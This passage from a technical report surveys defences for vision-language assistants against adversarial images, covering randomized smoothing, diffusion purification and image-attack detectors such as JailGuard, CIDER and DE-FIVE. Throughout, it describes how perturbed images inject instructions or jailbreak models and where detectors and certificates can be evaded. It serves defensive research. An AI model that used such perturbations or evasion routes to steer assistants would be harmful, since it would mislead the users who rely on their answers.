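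An outsider attacking a commercial assistant also has to work without knowing its preprocessing, which the company doesn't publish. Images that Zhang and colleagues computed on MiniGPT-4 did not make OpenAI's GPT-4o more positive. It gave positive answers to 23% of questions about those images, compared with 28% for clean images. The researchers suggest that unknown preprocessing or a different encoder may explain this. If the company also ran a purifier, an outsider would probably have to optimise images against a stand-in, which works only if different purifiers have similar weaknesses. The transfer test in *TARO* suggests that purifiers don't always share weaknesses, although it involved classifiers and was run by the researchers who proposed the defence.

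### What a convincing test would contain

Most of the requirements follow from the failures above:

1. The defender states what the attacker knows, including the purifier's weights and the range of its random choices, and publishes enough for others to repeat the attack. The attacker gets as much computing time as the attack can use.
2. The attack uses gradients through the whole defence, including any steering or stopping rule. If memory doesn't allow that, the shortcut with fewer denoising steps is better than the adjoint method or BPDA.
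3. The number of random draws rises until more draws stop helping.
4. Each finished image goes through the purifier many times, and the results show the average as well as the worst case.
5. The attacks include smooth perturbations, since a limit per colour value favours the fine patterns that purifiers remove best.
6. For an assistant, the attacker pursues injection goals, and the scoring covers both whether the goal was met and whether the user's question got a correct answer.

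Testing with several attacks is better than testing with one, provided that the tester counts an image as broken when any of the attacks succeeds on it. If one attack breaks half of the images and another breaks the other half, each leaves 50% robust accuracy on its own, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image leaves 0%.

Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that something is wrong with the gradients. One-step attacks may beat attacks with many steps, attacks without gradients may beat attacks with them, or random search may find adversarial images that the gradient attack missed. The other two signs are that a larger perturbation budget doesn't raise the success rate, and that an unlimited budget doesn't bring it to 100%, even though the attacker can then replace the whole picture. Researchers have since treated the absence of these signs as proof that a defence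 is sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the list is incomplete, so a defence can pass all five checks and still appear robust because of bad gradients.

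## What averaging over noisy copies can prove

Even a careful test with adaptive attacks shows only that the attacks tried didn't work. For image classifiers, randomised smoothing can prove that no perturbation below a certain size will change the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Earlier researchers had proved looser guarantees of this kind. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact limit of what the method can guarantee.

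### A vote with a guaranteed radius

Take any classifier $f$ and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image $x$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and $p_B$ the probability that it gets the runner-up. Then $g$ returns the same label for every image $x+\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2<R$, where

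$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The length $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)=-1.28$. Colour values run from 0 to 1 here, so $\sigma=0.25$ means noise of about 64 grey levels.

A perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The proof works because the old and new clouds still overlap heavily after a small shift, so the vote shares can't change much, however erratic $f$ is. In the worst case, $f$ has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and the share of copies with the top label falls from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. With $p_A=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.25$, a perturbation of length 0.25 can lower the share to 61%. At length 0.32, the share can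 fall to 50%, and the vote may flip. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can extend $R$ using these probabilities alone, since for any longer perturbation some classifier with the same probabilities changes its majority label.

A defender never sees the clean image, but the guarantee also applies around the attacked one. If the guaranteed radius around the attacked image is larger than the perturbation, the clean image lies within that radius and gets the same label. That label can still be wrong, because the guarantee covers only whether the two labels match.

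Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on $p_A$, with at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate was false. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. A vote over 100 copies without a certificate took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images because no label was far enough ahead. An attacker can cause abstentions by bringing two labels close to a tie, and the user with a poisoned chart would then get no answer.

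### The radius against the usual budget

With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is $0.125\times2.56=0.32$. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, and changing each one by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length $\sqrt{150{,}528}\times 8/255\approx12.2$, which is 38 times the radius. A perturbation of length 0.32, spread evenly, changes each value by about a fifth of one grey level, which is too little for an ordinary image file to store. The certificate does cover some changes that a file can store, such as one grey level at 6,600 of the values, but not the usual attack budget of 8/255.

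A more confident classifier doesn't close the gap. The next table shows the largest radius that a defender can prove with 99.9% confidence when every noisy copy gets the same label. The values are this report's own calculations from Cohen and colleagues' formula.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Largest provable radius at σ = 0.25 | Same length spread evenly, in grey levels per value |
|---|---|---|
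| 10 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.63 |

More noise widens the radius, but covering a length of 12.2 at $p_A=0.9$ would take $\sigma=9.5$, a standard deviation more than nine times the full range from black to white. Larger images don't help. Cohen and colleagues point out that a high-resolution picture stays recognisable under more noise, so $\sigma$ can grow with the resolution. But doubling the width and height also doubles the length of an 8/255 perturbation, so the ratio of the radius to that length stays roughly the same.

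An image without a certificate may still be robust. The worst case in the proof is a very particular classifier, and a real network may resist perturbations much larger than $R$.

### Denoising before the vote

The theorem holds for any $f$, but the radius is useful only if $f$ recognises noisy images, and ordinary classifiers have hardly seen any. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy pictures. Hadi Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier and treated the pair as $f$. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a downloaded diffusion model as the denoiser, with no further training:

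1. Find the diffusion time $t$ at which $\sigma^2=(1-\alpha(t))/\alpha(t)$, so that the model's own noise level matches $\sigma$.
2. Add the noise and scale the image by $\sqrt{\alpha(t)}$.
3. Run the denoiser once and take its best guess at the clean image.
4. Classify the result, then repeat with fresh noise and count the labels.

Diffusion models use colour values from −1 to 1, which doubles every length, so Carlini and colleagues halve the radius to compare it with earlier work. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, which is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies at the given radius. Clean accuracy is in brackets.

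| Radius | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

Some of the improvement comes from a much stronger classifier, which was also trained on additional data. At radius 3.0, the best specially trained system in the comparison did better, with 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that when the noise is heavy, the diffusion model adds content that wasn't in the original image, which pushes the classifier toward the wrong label.

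They also denoise in a single step to limit invented detail. At $\sigma=1$, one step gave a blurry but mostly faithful picture, while the usual chain of many steps gave a sharper picture with details that didn't belong to the original scene. Each step of that chain adds fresh noise, which destroys information. A chain that adds no fresh noise did better than a single step on the small CIFAR-10 photographs, raising one classifier's accuracy at $\sigma=1$ from 35.8% to 53.8%.

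DiffPure also adds noise and removes it, but it gives the model one purified image and takes no vote, so it has no such certificate. Voting takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues drew 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet photograph and report 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. A certificate would therefore take about four hours if that figure applies to each copy, or eight minutes if it applies to each batch. They tested only classification, and *Beyond Classification* (2025) has since extended the evaluation to other image tasks, noise levels and attacks.

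### Why free-form text has no majority label

Suppose an assistant writes a paragraph about each of 1,000 noisy copies of a share-price chart. Probably no two paragraphs are identical. The most common reply is then about as probable as the runner-up, so $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ and the radius are both near zero.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues, in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, avoid this problem by using an oracle to sort replies into a few classes, such as harmful and harmless, or the commands that a robot can carry out. The vote is then over classes, so the theorem applies again. This suits jailbreaks, where the defender knows in advance which distinction matters. In an injection attack, the attacker can choose to change a property of the reply that the oracle ignores. For example, a toxicity filter would class a false stock recommendation as harmless, so the certificate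 that the class had not changed would be correct even though the attack had succeeded.

A defender can also do without a majority. Cohen and colleagues quote a more general result from later work, which bounds how often any yes-or-no property can appear. If a share $p$ of the replies to noisy copies has the property, a perturbation can raise the share to at most

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big).$$

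If 1% of replies contain a link and $\sigma=0.25$, a perturbation of length 0.25 can raise that share to at most 9%, and one of length 0.5 to at most 37%. At length 12.2 the limit is practically 100%, so it rules nothing out. Sorting the replies differently solves the problem of free-form text but doesn't enlarge the radius.

### SmoothVLM and PromptSmooth

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, developed SmoothVLM, the masking-and-voting defence that did well in Yang and colleagues' injection tests against attackers who didn't know about it. They designed it for patches, where the attacker changes a small area as much as they like. Their paper calls the defence certifiable, but its guarantee depends on an assumption called q-instability: blacking out at least a share $q$ of a patch's pixels makes the attack fail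 with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. For a patch of $m\times n$ pixels and a mask that blacks out each pixel of the image with probability $p$, the chance $a$ that one masked copy defeats the attack satisfies

$$a\ \ge\ (1-\epsilon-\mu)\sum_{k=\lceil qmn\rceil}^{mn}\binom{mn}{k}p^k(1-p)^{mn-k}.$$

The sum is the chance that the mask covers enough of the patch, and $\mu$ accounts for the effect of masking the rest of the picture. With $N$ copies, the vote succeeds with probability $\sum_{t\ge N/2}\binom{N}{t}a^t(1-a)^{N-t}$.

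For a 50×50 patch with $q=10\%$, a 15% mask is practically certain to cover enough. If $\epsilon+\mu=5\%$, then $a$ is about 0.95, and a vote over ten copies would fail about three times in a million. That figure depends on the 5%, which comes from Sun and colleagues' test on 300 attacked images, where random masking reduced the attack success rate to around 5%. If a few unusual patches survive nearly every mask, voting won't stop them, and an attacker would look for those patches. Cohen and colleagues' certificate avoids this problem because it uses votes on the image in question and assumes nothing about the attack.

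Sun and colleagues tested an attacker who averages over random masks, and the optimisation had trouble reaching the loss that a successful attack needs. They add that averaging would make their slower attack, which already takes half an hour, at least ten times longer. An attacker could still spend five hours on a single image.

SmoothVLM's voting method is a bigger obstacle to using it in an assistant. A second language model checks whether each reply means the same as the text the attacker wanted. Researchers know that text in an experiment, but a deployed assistant would not. The defence needs 10 to 20 VLM calls per image, plus calls to the second model, and ten copies took under a minute. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the defence remains vulnerable to perturbations spread over the whole image.

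*PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) stays closer to the original theorem and applies it to medical VLMs that classify scans by comparing the image with text. The method freezes the model and learns a few extra input vectors that help it recognise noisy scans, which avoids retraining the model or adding a denoiser. One model can then handle several noise levels. The paper tests the method on three medical VLMs and six datasets. Because the method certifies a label within a radius, it still needs many noisy copies and offers no guarantee for a written report on the scan.

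### DiffCAP's recovery theorem

DiffCAP, which adds noise until the image's embedding settles, comes with a theorem about what Fu and colleagues call a "provable recovery region". They take the size of the perturbation as given and use Cohen and colleagues' result to find how much noise would cover it. If noisy copies of the clean image get the right label with probability at least $p_1$ and any other label with probability at most $p_2$, let

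$$M=\ln\!\Big(1+\Big(\frac{2\|\delta\|_2}{\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)}\Big)^{2}\Big),\qquad t_{\min}=\frac{\sqrt{\beta_{\min}^2+2\kappa M}-\beta_{\min}}{\kappa},$$

where $\kappa=\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min}$ is the total rise in the noise schedule. From diffusion time $t_{\min}$ onwards, the right label is also the most common one for noisy copies of the attacked image. DiffCAP uses $\beta_{\min}=0.1$ and $\beta_{\max}=20$. The table shows this report's own arithmetic for a mild attack that changes every value of a 224×224 image by 2/255, with $p_1=0.9$ and $p_2=0.1$.

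| | Colour values from 0 to 1 | Colour values from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the perturbation | 3.04 | 6.09 |
| $M$ | 1.89 | 3.16 |
| $t_{\min}$ | 0.43 | 0.56 |

The second column applies if the purifier uses the usual scale for diffusion models. In Fu and colleagues' measurements, DiffCAP usually stopped before time 0.075. At that time and with the same probabilities, the theorem covers a change of about a tenth of a grey level per value, while the attack makes a change of two levels. Greater confidence helps only a little, since $t_{\min}$ is still 0.39 with $p_1=0.999$ and $p_2=0.001$. It would fall to 0.075 only if the classifier mislabeled noisy copies of the clean image less than once in $10^{124}$ tries.

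The theorem also assumes that $p_1$ and $p_2$ hold at every time from 0 to 1, although less than 1% of the picture's contrast is left at time 1. The proof needs them only at $t_{\min}$, but even that is demanding. A time of 0.56 corresponds to $\sigma\approx2.4$ for pixel values from 0 to 1. Carlini and colleagues' classifier had only 60% clean accuracy at $\sigma=1$, even with a denoiser in front of it, whereas Fu and colleagues' theorem concerns the noisy image itself.

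Another printed condition, $\beta_{\min}\ge M$, fails with DiffCAP's settings, where $\beta_{\min}=0.1$ and $M=3.16$. This is easier to repair, because the proof needs the condition only to ensure that $t_{\min}\le1$, and $M\le10.05$ is enough for that.

Fu and colleagues' second theorem, that embeddings change less and less as noise grows, also holds only from $t_{\min}$ onward, because it assumes a well-behaved encoder only from then on. At the times when DiffCAP normally stops, neither theorem applies to an attack of this size. DiffCAP also draws the noise once and doesn't take a vote, so a guarantee about the most common label wouldn't cover a single run.

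Fu and colleagues extend the argument to VLMs by noting that a question with a fixed list of answers is a classification task. For open-ended text, they argue that recovering the embedding is necessary for a robust answer. Recovery doesn't guarantee such an answer, so the case for DiffCAP on captions and open questions must rest on its test results.

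## How detectors score a single image

Transformations, purifiers and votes are meant to get the right answer out of an attacked image, while a detector only has to recognise the attack. Detectors differ mainly in what their score measures. The score can reflect how much the model's response changes when the image changes slightly, how well the image agrees with a piece of text, or how unusual the model's internal vectors or the image's frequencies are. It sometimes depends on the user's question as well as the image.

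### Consistency under small changes

The idea that an attacked image reacts more strongly to small changes than a clean one comes from work on classifiers. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) proposed classifying each image twice, once as it arrives and once after a "squeezer" $s$ such as bit-depth reduction or smoothing. The score is the total difference between the two lists of label probabilities:

$$\text{score}(x)=\|f(x)-f(s(x))\|_1 .$$

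Squeezing a clean picture might change the classifier's output from 99% "cat" and 1% "dog" to 97% and 3%, which gives a score of 0.04. Squeezing an attacked picture of a cat might change the output from 95% "dog" to 90% "cat", which gives a score of 1.7 out of a possible 2. Each squeezer requires one extra run of the classifier.

According to *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), bit-depth reduction removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few, so the two complement each other. The original detector reached 99.74% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Against a stronger attack, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports 98.80% on handwritten digits and 87.50% on CIFAR-10. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), notes that detection worked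 when the attacker did not know about it. *Adversarial Example Defenses* had already presented adversarial images that keep the same label before and after squeezing.

A VLM has no short list of labels, so a detector has to compare something else. Zhang and colleagues tried comparing embeddings. They altered each of their self-interpreting images with six ordinary operations and measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the altered copy. The table gives the averages and standard deviations.

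| Operation | MiniGPT-4, clean | MiniGPT-4, perturbed | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.880 ± 0.079 | 0.555 ± 0.114 | 0.417 ± 0.177 | 0.390 ± 0.129 |
| Blur | 0.621 ± 0.140 | 0.549 ± 0.091 | 0.525 ± 0.149 | 0.374 ± 0.129 |
| Shift, rotation and scaling | 0.851 ± 0.128 | 0.552 ± 0.147 | 0.410 ± 0.189 | 0.312 ± 0.127 |
| Colour changes | 0.854 ± 0.143 | 0.545 ± 0.133 | 0.337 ± 0.047 | 0.407 ± 0.131 |
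| Mirror image | 0.990 ± 0.007 | 0.706 ± 0.122 | 0.322 ± 0.099 | 0.275 ± 0.029 |
| Change of perspective | 0.966 ± 0.056 | 0.725 ± 0.249 | 0.703 ± 0.384 | 0.619 ± 0.371 |
| Average | 0.860 | 0.605 | 0.452 | 0.396 |

The method looks promising on MiniGPT-4. If the scores follow bell curves, a detector that mirrors the image and flags any similarity below 0.95 would catch about 98% of the perturbed images and almost never flag a clean one. The method also separated the two groups on InstructBLIP, with average scores of 0.496 and 0.310. On LLaVA, the ranges overlap so much that a random perturbed image would score below a random clean one only about 60% of the time. Colour changes affected LLaVA's scores for clean images more than those for perturbed ones. LLaVA's embeddings are unstable even without an attack. Compressing a clean image lowers its similarity to the original to 0.417, while two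 unrelated photographs have a similarity of 0.230.

The MiniGPT-4 result is in doubt because another table in the same paper gives the average similarity between clean images and altered copies as 0.685 instead of 0.860, apparently for the same six operations. That would shrink the gap to the perturbed images from 0.26 to 0.08. Zhang and colleagues also used only 15 photographs, with a large perturbation budget of 32/255, and did not set a threshold. Charts might give different results from photographs, because mirroring a chart reverses its writing.

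### JailGuard: comparing the answers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JAILGUARD*, a separate team from the one behind self-interpreting images, compare the model's answers instead of its embeddings. Their detector takes an image and a question and works as follows:

1. Make eight altered copies of the image, using operations such as rotation, cropping, masking and blurring. The default setting mixes three operations that did well on development data.
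2. Ask the VLM the same question about each copy.
3. Turn each answer into a vector and compute the cosine similarity $S_{i,k}$ between every pair.
4. Divide each row of this 8×8 table by its sum, which gives a distribution $Q_i$ for each answer.
5. Compare every two rows by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{i,j}=\sum_k Q_i(k)\log\big(Q_i(k)/Q_j(k)\big)$, which is zero when the rows are identical.
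6. Flag the input if any divergence reaches the threshold, which is 0.025 for images on MiniGPT-4, or if all eight answers are refusals.

One outlying answer can be enough to flag an image. Suppose that seven answers are identical and the eighth has the same similarity to each of them. The largest divergence is 0.012 if that similarity is 0.8 and 0.031 if it is 0.7, so the detector flags the input when the similarity falls below about 0.72. A model whose wording varies from reply to reply could produce such an outlier from a harmless image.

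The JailGuard paper reports 82.90% accuracy on images, but the result depends heavily on the model being protected. In *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested JailGuard on jailbreak images. It caught 94% with GPT-4V, 70% with MiniGPT-4, 40% with LLaVA-1.5 and 32% with InstructBLIP. They attribute the differences to safety training. Once an alteration breaks the attack, a well-trained model refuses the harmful request, and the refusal stands out from the other answers. A poorly trained model may comply every time, so its answers stay similar.

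This explanation matters for prompt injection because the model has no reason to refuse a user's question about a share-price chart. JailGuard would have to detect that some answers are no longer slanted, even though all of them describe the same chart.

JailGuard is also slow. Xu and colleagues found that it raised the time per query from 6.4 to 53.2 seconds with LLaVA-1.5, and by a factor of eight to nine across five models. Its developers found that four copies worked almost as well as eight, which would roughly halve the time.

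### MirrorCheck: drawing the caption

Many attacks make a VLM describe something that isn't in the picture. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu et al., 2024) tests for this mismatch. The VLM describes the input, a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion generates an image from the description, and an image encoder embeds both images. If the cosine similarity of the two embeddings is below a threshold, MirrorCheck flags the input.

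Comparing the description directly with the input image would take less computation, but a detector that did this with CLIP was right only 51% to 62% of the time. One likely reason is that several of the attacks had moved the image's embedding towards the false scene, so the image matched the false caption. MirrorCheck has the same weakness if it uses the attacker's encoder, so Fares and colleagues average over several encoders. One version also picks the image generator and encoders at random for each input and adds a little noise to the encoders' weights.

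The threshold is the value at which the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by the most. This gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed attack, which makes sense for a test set in which half the images are attacked, but not for a product that receives mostly harmless images.

The next table shows the share of images that each detector classified correctly in Fares and colleagues' tests. Half of the images were clean, so guessing would score 50%. For feature squeezing, Fares and colleagues compared the VLM's captions of each image before and after squeezing it. CIDER is Xu and colleagues' detector, described below.

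| Model and attack | Feature squeezing | CIDER | JailGuard | MirrorCheck | MirrorCheck, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, targeted transfer | 52% | 81% | 79% | 90% | 93% |
| BLIP-2, targeted transfer | 61% | 84% | 82% | 93% | 94% |
| MiniGPT-4, targeted transfer | 54% | 85% | 85% | 66% | 67% |
| LLaVA, untargeted | not given | 83% | 85% | 82% | 85% |
| OpenFlamingo, untargeted | not given | 84% | 87% | 81% | 81% |

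Fares and colleagues write that MirrorCheck consistently outperforms the alternatives, but the table supports this only for BLIP and BLIP-2. On MiniGPT-4 it did far worse than CIDER and JailGuard, because the similarity scores for clean and attacked images were closer together. With one encoder and the lowest noise setting, the average similarity for BLIP was 0.707 for clean images and 0.481 for attacked ones, compared with 0.651 and 0.568 for MiniGPT-4. Feature squeezing, which had worked well on classifiers, was barely better than guessing when used to compare captions.

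MirrorCheck has little evidence for detecting a self-interpreting image, because such an image leaves the description largely correct. An image generated from an optimistic description of a chart would probably look much like one generated from a neutral description. Short answers are also a problem, because the word "yes" doesn't contain enough information to generate a useful image.

The full procedure takes about 15 seconds per image: 0.2 for the caption, 5 for the drawing and 10 for the comparison. Fares and colleagues report that cutting the generator from 50 steps to 10 reduces the total to 1.2 seconds, but they must also have sped up the comparison, since it alone takes 10 seconds.

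MirrorCheck was tested against one attack that accounted for its randomisation, using ten pairs of images and targets. With seven or more encoders, it was right over 98% of the time, compared with about 91% to 92% for the ordinary transfer attack on the same model. An attack designed to avoid detection should not be easier to detect than an ordinary one, so this attack was probably weak.

### CIDER: denoising in relation to the question

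Xu and colleagues' detector, CIDER, uses the user's question as its reference text. It runs a diffusion denoiser on the image for 350 steps and computes an embedding every 50 steps. With $E_q$ for the embedding of the question, $E_x$ for that of the original image and $E_d$ for that of a denoised copy, CIDER flags the image if at any point

$$\cos(E_q,E_x)-\cos(E_q,E_d)>\tau .$$

The reasoning is specific to jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues found that optimised jailbreak images are more similar to harmful questions than clean images are, as though the perturbation carried some of the harmful content. This similarity varies too much between questions to be a reliable score on its own, but denoising consistently lowers it for perturbed images and changes it less for clean ones.

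CIDER caught 79.69% of 800 pairs of harmful questions and attacked images, though the pairs combined 160 questions with apparently only five different images. It caught 93.87% of images from another jailbreak method. It needs no access to the VLM it protects and adds about one second per query. *MMJ-Bench* (2024), an independent comparison, found CIDER among the best defences against optimised jailbreak images.

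Xu and colleagues set CIDER's threshold to let 95% of clean images through, but they chose it using clean images paired with harmful questions. On MM-Vet, a test with ordinary questions, CIDER lowered the models' scores by roughly 30%. If refusals explain the whole drop, CIDER refused about 30% of harmless questions, far more than the intended 5%. *MMJ-Bench* also reports that both CIDER and JailGuard reduce performance on regular tasks and may misclassify many clean images. When Xu and colleagues passed the denoised image to the model instead of refusing, MM-Vet scores hardly changed, but the protection became much weaker.

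It is unclear how CIDER would perform against injection. An innocent question about a chart doesn't resemble harmful content, so the original reasoning doesn't apply. Still, CIDER was right 77% to 87% of the time in Fares and colleagues' tests, which involved false descriptions rather than jailbreaks. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested it on jailbreak text drawn as a picture, which it was not designed for, and measured an AUROC of 51.5%. At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless inputs, it caught 1% of attacks. Denoising probably leaves written words in place, so there is no change for the score to measure.

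### VLMGuard: learning from unlabelled traffic

All of the detectors so far compare two versions of something, but a detector can also run the VLM once and check whether its internal state looks unusual. Labelled examples for training such a detector are hard to get, because a company receives huge numbers of prompts and doesn't know which are malicious. *VLMGuard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a detector on this mixture of benign and malicious prompts without labels.

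They record the VLM's activation vector $f_i$ for each combination of image and text, and subtract the average $\mu$. Singular value decomposition then finds the directions $v_j$ in which the vectors vary the most, with singular values $\lambda_j$ that measure how much. Each prompt gets the score

$$\kappa_i=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lambda_j\,\langle f_i-\mu,\;v_j\rangle^2 ,$$

which is large if the prompt lies far from the average along the main directions. The idea is that most prompts are harmless and cluster near the average, while malicious ones are outliers. Prompts above a threshold get a provisional label of "malicious" and the rest get "harmless". Fang and colleagues then train a small classifier on these labels, and only this classifier screens new prompts.

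The second stage is needed because the main directions also reflect things like length and phrasing. When Fang and colleagues paraphrased harmless prompts by translating them into another language and back, their $\kappa$ scores rose and overlapped more with those of malicious prompts. The classifier kept the two groups further apart than $\kappa$ did.

Fang and colleagues argue that the method suits traffic in which attacks are rare, because the average then represents harmless prompts. But rarity also makes the malicious direction harder to find. If a share $\pi$ of prompts is malicious and the averages of malicious and harmless prompts are $\Delta$ apart, the malicious prompts add only about $\pi(1-\pi)\Delta^2$ to the variance along the line between the averages. The malicious direction becomes the leading one only if this added variance exceeds roughly $\sigma^2$, the largest variance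 of harmless prompts in any direction. At 1% malicious prompts, $\Delta$ must be about 10 times $\sigma$, and at 0.1% about 32 times. Using several directions relaxes the requirement, because the malicious one then only has to be among the top few.

Fang and colleagues tested mixtures with 0.1% to 10% malicious prompts and report an average AUROC 5.39% higher than that of GPT-5.4, the best alternative. Their five datasets mostly concern harmful or unsafe requests, so the result is not direct evidence about perturbed images that innocent users encounter. At run time, the detector needs only one pass through the VLM and the small classifier, but it must have access to the VLM's internal vectors.

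### DE-FIVE: frequencies and masked copies

Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) designed the detector in *DE-FIVE* with indirect prompt injection in mind. It adds a score computed from the pixels to one computed from the image encoder.

The pixel score uses a Fourier transform, which rewrites the whole image as a sum of waves, much as JPEG's cosine transform does for each block. Let $M(u,v)$ be the strength of each wave and $q(u,v)$ its share of the total strength. The score is

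$$S_{\text{DFT}}=\tfrac12\left(\frac{E_{\text{high}}}{E_{\text{low}}}+\sum_{u,v}q(u,v)\log q(u,v)\right).$$

$E_{\text{low}}$ is the sum of $M^2$ over the lowest-frequency waves, those within a radius of 8 of the point in the spectrum that represents the image's average brightness, and $E_{\text{high}}$ is the sum over all others. The first term therefore measures how much fine detail the image has. The second term is the negative of the spectrum's entropy.

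The paper's explanation of the second term, the entropy, doesn't match its formula. Under the formula, the term is zero when a single wave has all the strength, and for a 224×224 image it falls to −10.8 when the strength is spread evenly over all the waves. Zhong and colleagues write instead that it is close to zero when the strength is spread over many waves. Under the formula, adding fine noise to an image would raise the first term, the energy ratio, and lower the entropy, so the two should partly cancel when averaged. In the tests, however, the average did better than either term alone, with an AUROC of 86.5% on meta-instructions against 66.7% for the energy ratio and 83.2% for the entropy. The software may therefore differ from the printed formula.

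The pixel score should depend heavily on the perturbation budget, because energy grows with the square of the change. A perturbation at 8/255 has one sixteenth of the energy of a similar one at 32/255. Zhong and colleagues followed the recipe for self-interpreting images, which has a default budget of 32/255, but they don't state the budget they used.

For the encoder score, the detector makes 50 copies of the image and hides a random 99% of each. It averages the copies' embeddings $h(C_i(x))$ and subtracts the embedding of the full image:

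$$h_r(x)=\frac1{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}h\big(C_i(x)\big)-h(x).$$

It does the same for 32 known malicious images and averages the results into a reference vector. The score $S_{\text{RVE}}$ is the cosine similarity between $h_r(x)$ and this reference. Zhong and colleagues present $h_r$ as a measure of embedding stability. But with 99% of the image hidden, the averaged copies may look much the same for every image. In that case, $h_r$ mostly reflects the image's own embedding, and the score mainly shows whether the image resembles known attacks.

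The final score is $\alpha S_{\text{DFT}}+(1-\alpha)S_{\text{RVE}}$, with $\alpha=0.2$ for meta-instructions and 0.1 for jailbreaks. These weights are hard to interpret because the formula doesn't put the two scores on a common scale. $S_{\text{RVE}}$ lies between −1 and 1, while $S_{\text{DFT}}$ can be several units below zero. The detector requires 51 runs of the image encoder, but the VLM doesn't have to generate any text. Zhong and colleagues give neither a threshold nor a running time.

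### How the detectors compare

Zhong and colleagues tested DE-FIVE alongside five other detectors. Two of the five are methods for text. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, and GradSafe examines the model's gradients. The table gives the AUROC in percent on two VLMs, averaged over five types of meta-instruction (language, politics, formality, spam and sentiment), and for jailbreak images.

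| Detector | Meta-instructions, LLaVA-1.6 | Meta-instructions, Phi-3 | Jailbreaks, LLaVA-1.6 | Jailbreaks, Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 65.17 | 63.62 | 91.09 | 82.77 |
| JailGuard | 66.56 | 71.81 | 88.49 | 82.91 |
| MirrorCheck | 71.79 | 73.74 | 83.26 | 73.86 |
| Perplexity | 79.66 | 87.93 | 69.31 | 94.36 |
| VLMGuard | 92.87 | 92.11 | 94.27 | 95.74 |
| DE-FIVE | 95.35 | 94.87 | 95.22 | 96.03 |

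With LLaVA-1.6, JailGuard and MirrorCheck did much worse on meta-instructions than on jailbreaks. This fits how they work, since a self-interpreting image triggers no refusals and leaves the description mostly intact. With Phi-3, though, MirrorCheck did about equally badly on both. VLMGuard and DE-FIVE, which use internal vectors, led by more than 13 points on meta-instructions with LLaVA-1.6.

The comparison can't settle whether DE-FIVE or VLMGuard is better. The meta-instruction test has 300 malicious images but only 25 harmless ones, all from ImageNet. The malicious images are presumably the same 25 photographs perturbed for 12 different instructions, so a detector can't succeed merely by recognising a different kind of picture. But each harmless image accounts for 4 points of AUROC, and DE-FIVE leads VLMGuard by 2.5 points on LLaVA-1.6, so one photograph with an unusually high or low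 score could produce that difference. The set also can't measure a false-alarm rate between zero and 4%, or show how the detectors handle charts or screenshots.

Zhong and colleagues also chose the weights using the test results. With $\alpha=0.2$ for both kinds of attack, DE-FIVE's AUROC on jailbreaks would have been 93.01%, below VLMGuard's 94.27%. With 0.1 for both, it would still have led, at 94.98% on meta-instructions and 95.22% on jailbreaks. But a developer has to fix the weight before knowing which attack is coming, and choosing it on the test images gave DE-FIVE an advantage its competitors didn't have.

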